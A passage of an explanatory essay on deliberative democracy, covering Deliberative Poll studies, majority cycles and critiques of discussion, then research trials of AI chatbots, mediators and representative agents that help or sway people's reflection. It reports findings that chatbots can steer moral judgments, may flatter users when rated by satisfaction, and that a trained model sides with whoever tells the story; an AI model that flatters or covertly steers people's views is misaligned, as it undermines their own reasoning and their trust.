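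A larger sample is also less likely to produce the wrong majority by chance. If 55 per cent of the public would favour a law after reflecting, a random jury of 25 people would have a majority against it about 31 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent for a random sample of 501. The real figure for the larger sample is somewhat higher, because members of the same group influence one another. If the groups have 13 members each and differences between groups account for a twentieth of the variation in final opinions, the chance of a wrong majority rises to about 4 per cent.

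No sample is perfectly random, since some people refuse to come. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, reports that men, the young, the less educated and people with little interest in the subject are especially likely to be missing. Paying participants helps recruit people who would not otherwise give up a weekend to talk about policy. Without payment, the sample could resemble the 20 voters with time to spare who all favoured Y beforehand.

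### America in One Room

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, tried the method on some of the most divisive questions in American politics. In September 2019, 526 registered voters travelled to Dallas to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, and all but three finished. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited them from a nationally representative panel and recruited a control group of 844. From Thursday to Sunday, the participants alternated every 90 minutes between groups of about 13 people and sessions with the experts.

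Participants rated 47 proposals before and after the weekend, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Before the weekend, the parties were far apart on 26 of them. On each of these, most Democrats with an opinion were on one side and most Republicans on the other, and at least 15 per cent of each party chose the most extreme rating. The table gives the average ratings for eight of the 26.

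| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to stay | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| Keep protecting immigrants who came illegally as children | 8.7 | 9.3 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific trade agreement | 7.2 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
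| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.9 | 1.8 | 7.5 | 5.7 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

Over one weekend, the share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to go home first fell from 79 to 40 per cent, and the share of Democrats who supported the savings bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent. The parties' averages moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. Compared with the control group, whose opinions hardly changed, the parties moved significantly closer or ended up on the same side on 20.

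People who started at 0 or 10 became more moderate on all 26 proposals. Someone at the end of a scale can only move inwards, so some of this would have happened without any discussion. But the control group also included people at the ends of the scale, and the difference between the two groups was significant on every proposal. Participants also felt warmer towards the other party, by 13 points out of 100 among Democrats and 14 among Republicans.

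Fishkin and colleagues suggest that many partisans had never seriously considered the other side's arguments, so a balanced discussion gave them reasons they had not heard. This would explain why Republicans became more sympathetic to immigrants and Democrats became more worried about the cost of ambitious programmes. A briefing that favoured one party on every issue would probably not have moved people in both directions, but the actual briefing could still have leaned left on immigration and right on spending.

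The parties' convergence does not show that people had reflected well. On refugees, for example, the Democrats moved further from the middle of the scale, and the gap narrowed only because the Republicans moved more than twice as far in the same direction. Both parties might have recognised a good argument or responded to the same moving story from someone with undocumented relatives. Some participants did have such relatives, and their experiences came up in the groups. No undocumented immigrants took part, because the sample included only registered voters.

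### Ten months later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed the participants and the control group again in July 2020 (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, 2024). They averaged each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). By then the participants' scores had moved much of the way back to where they began, and the remaining change could no longer be distinguished from the control group's.

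Fishkin and colleagues argue that it does not matter much if participants' views change after the poll, when the purpose is to consult the public. They want to know what people think while the arguments are fresh in their minds. Afterwards, people forget, return to their usual friends and news, and live through an election campaign. This defence is reasonable if the participants merely forgot the arguments, just as a juror's verdict can be sound even if she could not explain it a year later.

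But some participants may have thought of objections once they were home, or realized that they had been swayed by the unusual friendliness of the weekend. A reflective preference should survive such second thoughts. Researchers could distinguish second thoughts from forgetting by inviting participants back after a year, reminding them of the arguments on both sides, and asking them to decide again. Those who returned to their Dallas opinions had probably just forgotten the reasons for them.

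The participants' votes differed from the control group's for longer than their opinions did. Shortly before the 2020 election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 points among the participants but by 4 in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely, were more likely to think their opinions worth listening to, and knew more about who controlled Congress.

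That explanation accounts for only a small part of the gap. A difference of 24 points in Biden's lead amounts to roughly 12 points in his share of the vote. The researchers estimated that the change in policy opinions over the weekend raised the probability of voting for Biden by about 2 points, and the other three signs of awakening had no significant effect on voting intention. They also checked whether different kinds of people had dropped out of the two groups and found that they had not. The weekend may well have influenced the votes, but it is unclear how, and it is hard to count the effect as reflection when nobody can trace it to a reason.

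### Why a shared ordering prevents majority cycles

Deliberation could make aggregation easier even if people still disagree. Ana, Ben and Cleo's preferences form a majority cycle partly because Cleo ranks the narrow law last, below the ban. After discussion, she might still want the wide law most but decide that the narrow law is better than the ban.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
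|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ban | Narrow law | Wide law |
| Ben | Narrow law | Wide law | Ban |
| Cleo, after discussion | Wide law | Narrow law | Ban |

Ben and Cleo now prefer the narrow law to the ban, and Ana and Ben prefer the narrow law to the wide one, so the narrow law beats both. The three people still have different first choices.

The cycle has disappeared because all three rankings now fit one line, running from the ban through the narrow law to the wide law. Each person has a favourite somewhere on this line and likes the other options less the further they are from it. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. With three options, this means only that nobody ranks the middle option last. Before Cleo changed her mind, no ordering worked, because whichever option went in the middle was somebody's last choice.

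The same reasoning applies to a group of any odd size. If the voters are lined up by their favourite option, from the ban to the wide law, the middle voter's favourite beats both of the others. If her favourite is the narrow law, she and everyone on the wide side of her prefer it to the ban, and she and everyone on the ban side of her prefer it to the wide law. Each of these groups is a majority. If her favourite is the ban or the wide law, more than half of the voters rank that option first. The order of the votes therefore cannot change which option wins.

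List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether deliberation moves people towards a shared ordering. For each issue, they found the ordering that fitted the most people's rankings and recorded the share of people it fitted. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, that share was originally two-thirds, the lowest possible with three options unless people are indifferent between some of them. The data covered 13 issues from nine Deliberative Polls, including electricity supply in Texas, an airport in New Haven, the British monarchy and whether Australia should become a republic.

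On average the share rose by 10 percentage points. It rose by 15 points among participants who scored well on factual questions at the end and by 5 among the rest, which suggests that learning contributed to the increase. Agreement on the best option fell slightly on average, so people seem to have come to see the choice in similar terms while still disagreeing about what to choose. On eight of the 13 issues, the option that could beat every other in a majority vote was different after deliberation. If the sample's final preferences are closer to the public's reflective preferences than its initial ones, an ordinary vote would have picked the wrong option on those eight issues.

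The increase came entirely from issues that had received little or moderate public attention. On the three most prominent issues (the monarchy, the republic and the airport), the share was 75 per cent beforehand and did not rise. List and colleagues had expected little change on these, because people had already heard them discussed. Assisted dying is also prominent, so a weekend's discussion might do little to remove a cycle.

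A shared ordering is also not always an improvement. Cleo originally objected to the narrow law because of a respectable view about equal treatment. A briefing that presents the three laws as small, medium and large amounts of the same thing may lead her to drop that objection without answering it. The group would then have a stable winner partly because of how the briefing was laid out. List and colleagues also allow that people may copy their rankings from politicians they trust, although the larger change among knowledgeable participants suggests that copying is not the whole explanation.

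### Confident and educated speakers

In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that discussion favours people who already have advantages. Some speakers have more practice at making calm, orderly arguments, and listeners take some kinds of people more seriously whatever they say. She cited research on American juries, in which men and people with more education or higher-status jobs tended to talk more and to lead. Demanding reasonable, moderate speech can also discredit people who are angry or argue from their own experience. Sanders suggested giving more room to testimony, in which people tell their stories in their own way and others have to listen.

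If she is right, a random sample does not guarantee that the result represents everyone. The sample could include a woman who cleaned hospital wards for 20 years and knows how staff talk to patients they find difficult. If she explains this only once and badly, the group might side with a solicitor who has never been seriously ill.

Luskin and colleagues looked for signs of this in 21 Deliberative Polls. Their standard is the attitude each person would have with unlimited information and reflection, which is close to a reflective preference. Nobody can observe that attitude, so they tested for three patterns that would suggest that social pressure was driving the changes:

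- Homogenisation, in which the opinions within a group become more alike.
- Polarisation, in which the group's average moves towards the nearer end of the scale.
- Domination, in which the group's average moves towards the initial average of its men, its better-educated members or its richer members.

These patterns should be common and strong if people mostly sought approval and deferred to high-status speakers. The researchers expected each pattern to appear about as often as its opposite if people mostly weighed arguments. The data covered 372 groups and 139 issues, which gave 2,601 group-issue pairs.

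Homogenisation occurred in about 60 per cent of the combinations, but it was slight, equivalent on average to two people in a group of 20 each moving a tenth of the scale towards the middle. Polarisation occurred in 45 per cent, so moves towards the middle were more common. Domination occurred in 45 to 49 per cent, depending on the kind of advantage. The average participant moved by about a fifth of the scale, so unchanged opinions do not explain these results. Advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other, and the advantaged moved slightly further.

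This is good evidence against a strong version of Sanders's objection, at least for random groups with moderators, but weaker evidence that people listened to one another equally. Suppose the graduates in a group start at an average of 0.8 in favour of a law and the others at 0.4. If the graduates do all the talking but something in the briefing brings everyone to 0.5, the measure records the opposite of domination. If a cleaner's story moves everyone to 0.9, it records domination, because the group has moved in the graduates' direction. Such errors may cancel out over thousands of cases, but the measure would still reveal little about who was heard. Luskin and colleagues make clear that they are measuring changes in opinion, not inequality in the conversation.

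Lindell notes studies in which people who know less change their opinions more. They may have more to learn, or they may be more willing to defer. Researchers could tell which by asking them afterwards to explain the argument that changed their minds, as Trouche and colleagues did with the Linda puzzle.

All three tests would also miss a bias that affected every group alike. If the briefing on assisted dying described hospices more vividly than it described pain that no hospice can relieve, opinion might shift against the law in every room without any sign of domination. The control group would not reveal this, because it never sees the briefing. Organisers could check by having two committees write separate briefings, giving each to a random half of the groups, and comparing the results. Having outsiders do more of the evaluations would also help, since Fishkin is an author of this one,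 of both studies of America in One Room and of the study of single-peaked preferences.

### Information and discussion

Bringing hundreds of people together is expensive, and it would be much cheaper just to send them the briefing. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer give some reason to think the briefing might be enough. They studied a citizens' jury of 12 people in Queensland, Australia, who considered what to do about a rough road through a coastal rainforest. The jurors first learned about the road and questioned witnesses, then discussed the options among themselves. Goodin and Niemeyer surveyed them before, between and after these stages, and found that opinions changed much more in the information stage than in the discussion.

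Goodin and Niemeyer concluded that much deliberation happens in a person's head, when she imagines how a question looks to others and weighs what they would say. If they are right, Nadia could do some of this while driving her bus.

By contrast, Fishkin and colleagues report that when researchers have separated the parts of a Deliberative Poll, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. In New Haven, half of the participants discussed the airport first and the other half started with how towns should share tax revenue, so researchers could compare people who had discussed an issue with people who had so far only had the chance to read about it. According to List and colleagues, most of the movement towards a shared ordering seemed to come from the discussions at the event.

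These findings may be compatible, because "information" meant different things. The Queensland jurors listened to witnesses, could question them, and knew they would soon have to discuss the road with 11 other people. Someone who receives a booklet at home has none of these reasons to pay attention. The Queensland discussion also came after the witnesses had testified, when the jurors had perhaps already heard the strongest arguments. And 12 people are too few to support a general conclusion.

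The Queensland result is also consistent with argument being important, because the jurors had to judge arguments from witnesses, such as an explanation of why a road would damage a reef. People seem to judge other people's reasons better than they produce their own, as the argumentative theory of reasoning holds, so hearing a good panel of opposing witnesses might provide most of the benefit of a discussion. Discussion within the group would still matter when a member knows something the witnesses do not.

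*Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change after deliberation to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments, though the link varies with how argument quality is defined. This is encouraging, but a correlation cannot show that the reasoning persuaded people. Good arguments may come from fluent speakers, who might have been persuasive even with weaker ones. Testing versions of the same arguments with deliberately weakened reasoning would help to separate the effect of reasoning from that of fluency.

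### Reasons to accept the sample's conclusions

Suppose Nadia does not take part in a Deliberative Poll on assisted dying. The organisers report that, after deliberating, 58 per cent of the sample opposed the narrow law. She supports the law, and may wonder why the views of 500 strangers should change her mind or decide the matter for her.

The poll gives her some evidence about herself. If 100 members of the sample started out supporting the narrow law for the same reasons she does, and 55 ended up opposing it, she has learned roughly how a weekend of reflection affects the views of people like her. An AI of the kind Yudkowsky imagined might give her a similar figure, but these 55 are real people who can tell her why they changed their minds. She might find their reasons convincing, or learn that they were worried about something she has already considered. Their reasons, and the changes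 among people who started where she did, are much more useful to her than a headline figure of 58 per cent.

Whether the result should bind Nadia is a separate question. O'Flynn and Sood, in *What Would Dahl Say?*, observe that in a democracy important decisions depend on the views of the people who will be bound by them. Nadia did not choose the sample and cannot vote it out. But a random draw avoids part of Estlund's objection to extra votes for the educated, because it does not rank anyone as wiser and she had the same chance of selection as everyone else. The organisers introduce a milder ranking afterwards, when they say that the sample's informed opinions deserve more weight than hers. She can accept this more easily than a graduate's extra vote, since she could have become as well informed in the same weekend.

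Most samples of this kind only advise, so their choice takes effect only if the rest of the public or its representatives agree. If a representative 20 of the 100 voters reflect and then everyone votes, X wins by 54 to 46. The sample's choice, Y, wins only if at least five of the 48 X supporters outside the sample switch to Y after hearing its conclusions. They might switch because they find the sample's reasons good or because they trust people like themselves. Trust would produce the reflective result here with very little effort, but it would also lead people to follow a sample that was mistaken.

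Ireland followed this route on abortion. In 2017, a citizens' assembly of 99 randomly chosen members voted by 64 per cent to allow abortion for any reason, usually within a time limit. The following year, 66 per cent of voters in a referendum voted to remove the constitutional ban. The questions differed and opinion was already changing, so the similar figures do not show that voters followed the assembly. But the referendum meant that nobody had to accept the assembly's view without a vote on the matter. In France, about three-quarters of a citizens' convention of 184 people supported some form of assisted dying in 2023, and in May 2025 the National Assembly passed a bill to allow it by 305 votes to 199.

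In England, a citizens' jury and the House of Commons reached different results on assisted dying. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent research body, assembled the jury in 2024. Of the 28 jurors who took part in the final vote, 20 favoured changing the law and seven opposed it. The Commons rejected its assisted dying bill two years later. The two results do not strictly conflict, because a juror could want the law changed and still reject that bill. The jury was also so small that, even if it were a perfectly random sample, its 71 per cent support for change would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

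A member of the public who wants to know what people like her would think has some reason to look to the jurors, who spent weeks on this one question and had no party or constituency to please. If she cares more about being able to remove the decision-makers, she has reason to prefer the Commons. She would learn more about what the public would conclude from a Deliberative Poll of 500 people on the actual bill than from either vote.

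## Trials of AI that helps people reflect and deliberate

A Deliberative Poll needs a venue, trained moderators and several hundred participants, and everyone else gets only a report of what the participants concluded. A chatbot can talk to one more person at almost no extra cost, so in principle every voter could get some help reflecting. Nadia could use one for a few minutes at the end of a shift. The conversation might raise a question she had never considered, or just persuade her to change her mind.

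### Seven minutes with a chatbot

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot's questions improve the discussion that follows. They paid 1,173 Americans to read a short, neutral briefing on one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, making people work, study or volunteer to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting the police use live facial recognition in public. Participants rated the policy from 1 to 7, then were randomly assigned to spend seven minutes talking to the chatbot, reflecting alone with written prompts, or watching an unrelated video. They then discussed the policy by text for ten minutes, with no AI present, in 391 groups of three whose members had all done the same seven-minute activity.

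The researchers instructed the chatbot to help each person state her view and her main reason for it, separate what she knew from what she assumed, and imagine how someone who disagreed might reason. It kept its replies to two or three sentences. It could raise an opposing consideration but not a series of objections, and it was not supposed to praise or criticise anyone's position. The written prompts asked about the same three things.

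On assisted dying, such a chatbot might ask Nadia how a doctor would establish that someone has six months to live. If she could not say, she would have found an assumption that her support for the narrow law depends on.

### The Discourse Quality Index

Li and colleagues compared the discussions using the Discourse Quality Index, which Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003 for scoring political debate. The index is based on Habermas's ideas about fair argument. The version used in this experiment scores each message on seven scales.

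| Scale | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Ignores what others said | Responds to someone's point |
| Level of justification | Gives no reason | Gives at least two complete reasons |
| Content of justification | Appeals to one group's interests | Appeals to the common good |
| Respect for groups | Only disparages the people affected | Says something positive about them |
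| Respect for demands | Only disparages others' proposals | Says something positive about them |
| Respect for counterarguments | Ignores them | Acknowledges their value |
| Constructive politics | Holds to a position | Offers a compromise on the issue itself |

A language model gave every message about the policy seven scores, including one for justification, then added them up and averaged the totals for each group. "I'm against it" scores zero for justification. One participant accepted that live facial recognition has advantages but called it "too wide a dragnet", and argued that searches after a crime, backed by a warrant, would do the same job. That message gives a reason, answers the other side and proposes an alternative.

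The table gives the differences between the conditions in standard deviations. Groups with opposing views had at least one supporter and one opponent of the policy.

| Comparison | All groups | 303 groups with opposing views | 88 other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot against video | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Chatbot against written prompts | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Written prompts against video | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.04 |

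Both of the chatbot's overall leads were statistically significant. About 62 per cent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if the chatbot had no effect. Written prompts made no detectable difference.

The chatbot's benefit appeared only in groups with opposing views. This is plausible, because people who have just imagined an opponent's reasons can use them only if their group includes an opponent. But the last column covers just 88 groups, so its margin of error includes a benefit as large as the one in groups with opposing views.

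### Who gained from the help

Li and colleagues tentatively conclude from the spread of individual scores that written prompts helped mainly the people who were already best prepared, while the chatbot helped more widely. Compared with the video condition, the highest scores were higher with written prompts but the lower half hardly differed, whereas scores with the chatbot were higher throughout the range.

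This difference could decide a vote. Among the 100 voters, X won by 51 to 49 when 21 people missed a conflict in their own views. An exercise that helps only people who already notice such conflicts would leave the result unchanged, but a chatbot that helps two of the 21 notice theirs would make Y the winner.

The evidence for the difference is thin, however. Nobody measured how well prepared the participants were beforehand, so "best prepared" means "scored highest in the discussion afterwards". The people who scored highest after using written prompts may not be the ones who would have scored highest without them. A better trial would test people's reasoning first, then compare how much strong and weak reasoners gained.

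People who used the written prompts rated their own understanding of the policy lower than people who had watched the video did. The lower ratings may have been accurate, since trying to explain how a policy works can show someone how little they know. People who used the prompts also took slightly more extreme positions, as the argumentative theory of reasoning predicts when people produce reasons on their own, but this effect was barely significant. People who had talked to the chatbot said they understood the other side's reasons better than the other two groups did, but the difference was small and had faded by the end of the discussion.

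Chatbot users were also more likely to change their opinions. During the seven minutes, 30 per cent changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23 per cent of those with written prompts and 17 per cent of those watching the video. By the end of the group discussion, average ratings in all three conditions had moved in the same direction by about three-quarters of a point. Li and colleagues infer that the chatbot did not systematically steer people. That is reassuring for people who go on to talk to others. But if Nadia voted straight after using the chatbot, no discussion would follow to correct any steering, and any shift during the conversation could carry over into her vote.

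### What a high score leaves out

The same language model acted as chatbot and scorer, so seven minutes of conversation might teach people to write in a way the model rates highly without improving their thinking. Li and colleagues had another Google model score the messages, and the two models' scores for the groups correlated at 0.88. They also had people score 108 of the messages. The human and AI totals correlated at 0.70, which is fairly good, but they were identical for only 15 per cent of messages, and scores on respect for groups were almost uncorrelated. The sample is too small to show whether human scorers would have found the same advantage for the chatbot.

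Even perfect scoring would measure only the form of a discussion. Someone who claims that doctors can predict a death to within a week, and bases two complete arguments on that claim, scores higher for justification than someone who correctly says they can't but doesn't elaborate. A participant who refuses to compromise on killing gets no points for constructive politics, whether or not she is right to refuse. A member who writes very little barely affects her group's average, so a group can score well even if one person hardly takes part.

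The index also does not show whether participants ended up with opinions they would keep a month later, after hearing the strongest objections.

### The Habermas Machine

AI can also help a group draft a joint statement. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe the Habermas Machine, which writes statements that people with different views can endorse. Some of these researchers helped to build the system and reported on it in 2024.

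Ana, Ben and Cleo would each first write a paragraph about assisted dying. One language model drafts perhaps 32 group statements from the three paragraphs. Another predicts, from each person's paragraph, how that person would rank the drafts. The system then uses the predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election. It can count them with the Schulze method, which picks the draft that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. If no draft does, the method uses the sizes of the majorities to choose a winner. The three people then rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the winner. The system writes new drafts that address their criticisms, and they vote again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

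In the 2024 experiments, participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and the machine took seconds to produce them while the mediators took minutes. Revising the statements after criticism increased approval, and groups were less divided at the end than at the start. A further experiment with a representative British sample gave similar results. When the builders tested the system with parts removed, they found that the simulated election contributed most.

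The rule for that election is a choice about fairness. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo would rate one statement 9, 9 and 2 out of 10, and another 6 each. Adding the ratings favours the first statement by 20 to 18, and so does a majority vote. A rule based only on the least satisfied person's rating, which an earlier version of the system used, favours the second. Adding ratings also rewards anyone who exaggerates, which is a reason to use rankings. Tessler and colleagues regard the separate voting rule as an advantage because people can see it and change it. But the rule does not fully control how much weight each opinion gets. The machine's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them, but its statements after the round of criticism gave the minority extra weight. Some people would welcome that, but a group that wanted every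 opinion to count equally would not.

The main argument for an AI mediator is scale. Fishkin has described a trilemma between treating people equally, including everyone and having them deliberate. A mass vote involves little deliberation, a Deliberative Poll includes few people, and an open online forum lets organised or privileged groups dominate. An AI mediator could read thousands of opinions, but the experiments used small groups, so nobody has shown that the method works for a whole country. Tessler and colleagues also accept that people may distrust a result when they cannot see how a language model produced the wording. They call for tools that continuously check whether the model treats participants fairly.

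Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, also favour using AI to help large numbers of people deliberate, but warn that minority views are often missing from both the text models learn from and the summaries they write. A voting rule cannot correct this if none of the 32 drafts expresses the minority's view.

Endorsement is also a doubtful measure of reflection. Ana, Ben and Cleo might all approve a statement that dying people deserve compassion, better hospices and protection from pressure without having learned anything, and the statement would leave open which law to pass. In this procedure they write only to the machine, so Ana sees Cleo's reasons only if the machine includes them. A system that searches for the most acceptable wording may well leave out the reason that would have made Ana reconsider.

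### Agents that speak for absent people

An AI agent could attend a meeting for Nadia while she drives her bus. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) built agents that interview a person about a policy question and then argue for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. A neutral agent drafts the policy and revises it after each round.

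The researchers first tried this on 1,000 open-ended discussions between agents representing simulated people. The agents agreed so easily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers then had the agents divide a budget among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another.

In the main experiment, 746 people each tried three procedures: joining a budget discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to such a discussion, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part in person, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. The discussions included no other humans, so the ratings do not show how sending an agent compares with meeting real people. Participants were evenly split when asked about that comparison.

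Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately and had not said things they wouldn't say. They could judge well whether an agent repeated their opinions, but those were the opinions they held at the interview. Among people who sent an agent, preferred budgets still moved by an average of 13.9 percentage points between the before and after surveys, so many ended with a view that differed from their original one and possibly from the one their agent had defended. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that people who are absent from a discussion cannot reconsider their views during it.

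Researchers can also test an agent by having it predict a person's choices. Gudiño and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models predicted people's policy choices better than political orientation did. This again measures how well the agent matches present preferences. To measure how well it matches reflective preferences, researchers would need a sealed test like the one for Yudkowsky's extrapolation, comparing the agent's conclusion with the one Nadia reaches after a real discussion.

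The agents' influence also depended on things that should not matter. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 budget discussions between agents representing simulated people and measured how close each final budget was to what each person had wanted. They defined similarity as 100 minus half the sum of the differences between the two budgets. If someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group gave each priority 25, the differences add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

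Agents got budgets closer to what their person wanted when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, named figures or spoke later. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than agents built on any of the other four models, and those built on Mistral Large had less. A voter who knew this would tell her agent to write at length and cooperate less. If every voter did the same, nobody would gain an advantage, but until then the people who understood the system best would have more say. Eighty per cent of the human participants were at least moderately worried about this kind of manipulation.

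### How easily AI changes moral judgments

An assistant that helps people reflect could also persuade them, deliberately or not. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 130 people in Japan about two trolley cases, one where a switch diverts the trolley and one where a man is pushed off a footbridge. Participants rated each sacrifice on a six-point scale from definitely inappropriate to definitely appropriate. They then watched a recording of ChatGPT writing an argument for the opposite view, read the argument aloud and rated the sacrifice again. Afterwards, 32 per cent had changed sides on the switch case and 37 per cent on the footbridge case.

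These figures probably overstate the effect of the arguments. The scale has no midpoint, so a single step from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" counts as changing sides. Some people would have changed their answer if the researchers had just asked again, and no group answered twice without reading an argument. No group read arguments from a human either, so the experiment cannot show that AI is unusually persuasive. The footbridge result is still striking, because at least 13 of the 130 people must have switched to approving of pushing the man. In total, 48 people changed sides, and only 35 had approved beforehand.

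In the footbridge case, older people who changed sides scored lower on nine of ten cognitive tests than those who did not. They may have needed the argument more, or been less able to rebut it. If the second explanation is right, giving everyone the same assistant would make the votes of people with the lowest cognitive scores depend most on what the assistant said.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. As with the contest that Lindauer and Singer won, the money raised does not show whether people responded to a good reason.

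### Chatbots with a moral outlook

A chatbot can influence people's moral views without arguing about a particular policy. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) programmed one chatbot to reason from moral rules (deontology) and another to reason from consequences (utilitarianism). First, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed the same dilemmas with a randomly assigned chatbot and judged them again.

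In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act does too little good to justify the harm, so both utilitarian and deontological outlooks reject it. In the other half, the act prevents a greater harm, so the outlooks conflict. Let C be the share of the first kind of dilemma in which a person rejects the act, and I the share of the second kind. In the standard calculation, her utilitarian score is C − I, which measures how far good consequences change her answer. Her deontological score is I / (1 − (C − I)), which estimates how often she rejects harm when she is not judging by consequences. Someone who rejects the act in 90% of the first kind and 60% of the second has a utilitarian score of 0.3 and a deontological score of about 0.86.

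After the conversations, people who had used the deontological chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on the deontological measure than people who had used the utilitarian one, who scored 0.98 standard deviations higher on the utilitarian measure. Two weeks later, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments, but some may just have remembered their earlier answers, because the dilemmas were the same each time.

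A further experiment with 274 Americans included a group that judged the dilemmas without AI, and each chatbot again moved people towards its moral approach. Participants then considered 11 proposed policies, including one to legalise euthanasia and assisted dying. The researchers estimated that the rule-based chatbot strengthened people's attachment to moral rules, which made them less willing to vote for each of the 11. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect on any policy.

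Human teachers also influence people, as the Riverside classes showed, but a country has thousands of teachers, and their leanings partly cancel out. If everyone uses the same chatbot, no other chatbot's leaning offsets its own. In a vote split 51 to 49, a chatbot that moves two voters in a hundred from the larger side to the smaller changes the winner. The result would be highly repeatable, because the same chatbot would push each new group of voters in the same direction.

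### Training a model to argue well

One possible solution to this problem is to train models to make better moral arguments. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried this with a small language model. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels such as *Les Misérables* and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both duties in any of them. The model wrote eight answers to a dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned moral theory, then compared them in pairs and picked the better argued answer in each pair. The training rewarded the winning answers. The researchers then tested the model on other moral questions.

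| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Took the side of whoever was telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Identified the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options. But it was as likely as before to side with whoever was asking, it accepted users' framing more often, and it did slightly worse on the fables, the only test with agreed answers. If Nadia told such a model that her mother was being selfish, it would be a little more likely to accept that without question, and its advice would be firmer.

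De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the easiest premise, which is often the one in the question. They trained only one small model, so larger ones might behave differently, and no human judged its arguments. Still, the result is a reason not to choose a chatbot for its arguing skill or consistency. Training a chatbot to raise scores on the Discourse Quality Index could go wrong in the same way, by producing discussions full of complete reasons and polite acknowledgements that don't bring anyone closer to what they would conclude on reflection.

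### Help with reflecting and substitutes for it

Enríquez and colleagues propose that AI should make it easier for people to get information, put their views into words and understand others, but should leave the thinking to them. They argue that understanding other people's perspectives and revising one's own beliefs take time, and that speeding them up would sacrifice what makes deliberation valuable. They also note that users may prefer agreement to challenge, so a company that judges its chatbot by user satisfaction may end up with one that flatters them.

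It is not always easy to tell whether a chatbot is helping someone decide or deciding for them. If a chatbot tells Nadia how often prognoses are wrong, it saves her an hour of searching and leaves the decision to her. If it points out that her belief in choice does not explain the six-month limit, it helps as a good teacher would. If it then suggests dropping the limit, it has made part of the decision, and she may accept the suggestion because she is tired. The chatbot in the trial by Li and colleagues mostly asked questions rather than making suggestions, which is probably the best reason to regard its effect as help.

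Researchers could test whether the chatbot replaced Nadia's own reflection. A week after using it, she would explain her view, without its help, to someone who disagrees and respond to an objection the chatbot never mentioned. If she can do this about as well as people who spent much longer reflecting, the chatbot has made up for some of the time she lacked. If she can only repeat its phrases, her vote largely reflects the chatbot's opinion.

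Another useful trial would split the public randomly in two and give each half an assistant built by people on a different side of the question, as organisers of a Deliberative Poll could do with briefings. If both halves reached similar conclusions, the designers' views would have had little influence. If not, the combined vote would depend partly on how many people had used each assistant.

AI representatives raise a harder problem, because their purpose is to act when the person is not there. On a minor question where Nadia would otherwise have no say, an agent that repeats her present opinion is better than nothing. On assisted dying, the agent could instead show her, before the vote, the arguments it had been unable to answer. She would need perhaps ten minutes to read them and decide whether she still held the view it had been defending.

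## Proposals for people who have reflected and still disagree

Even if Nadia and everyone else read every argument their agents could not answer, they might still disagree. Ana, Ben and Cleo have each reached a settled view on assisted dying, and more time, teaching or discussion may not change any of their minds. Their country will still have some law on the subject, even if it just keeps the old one.

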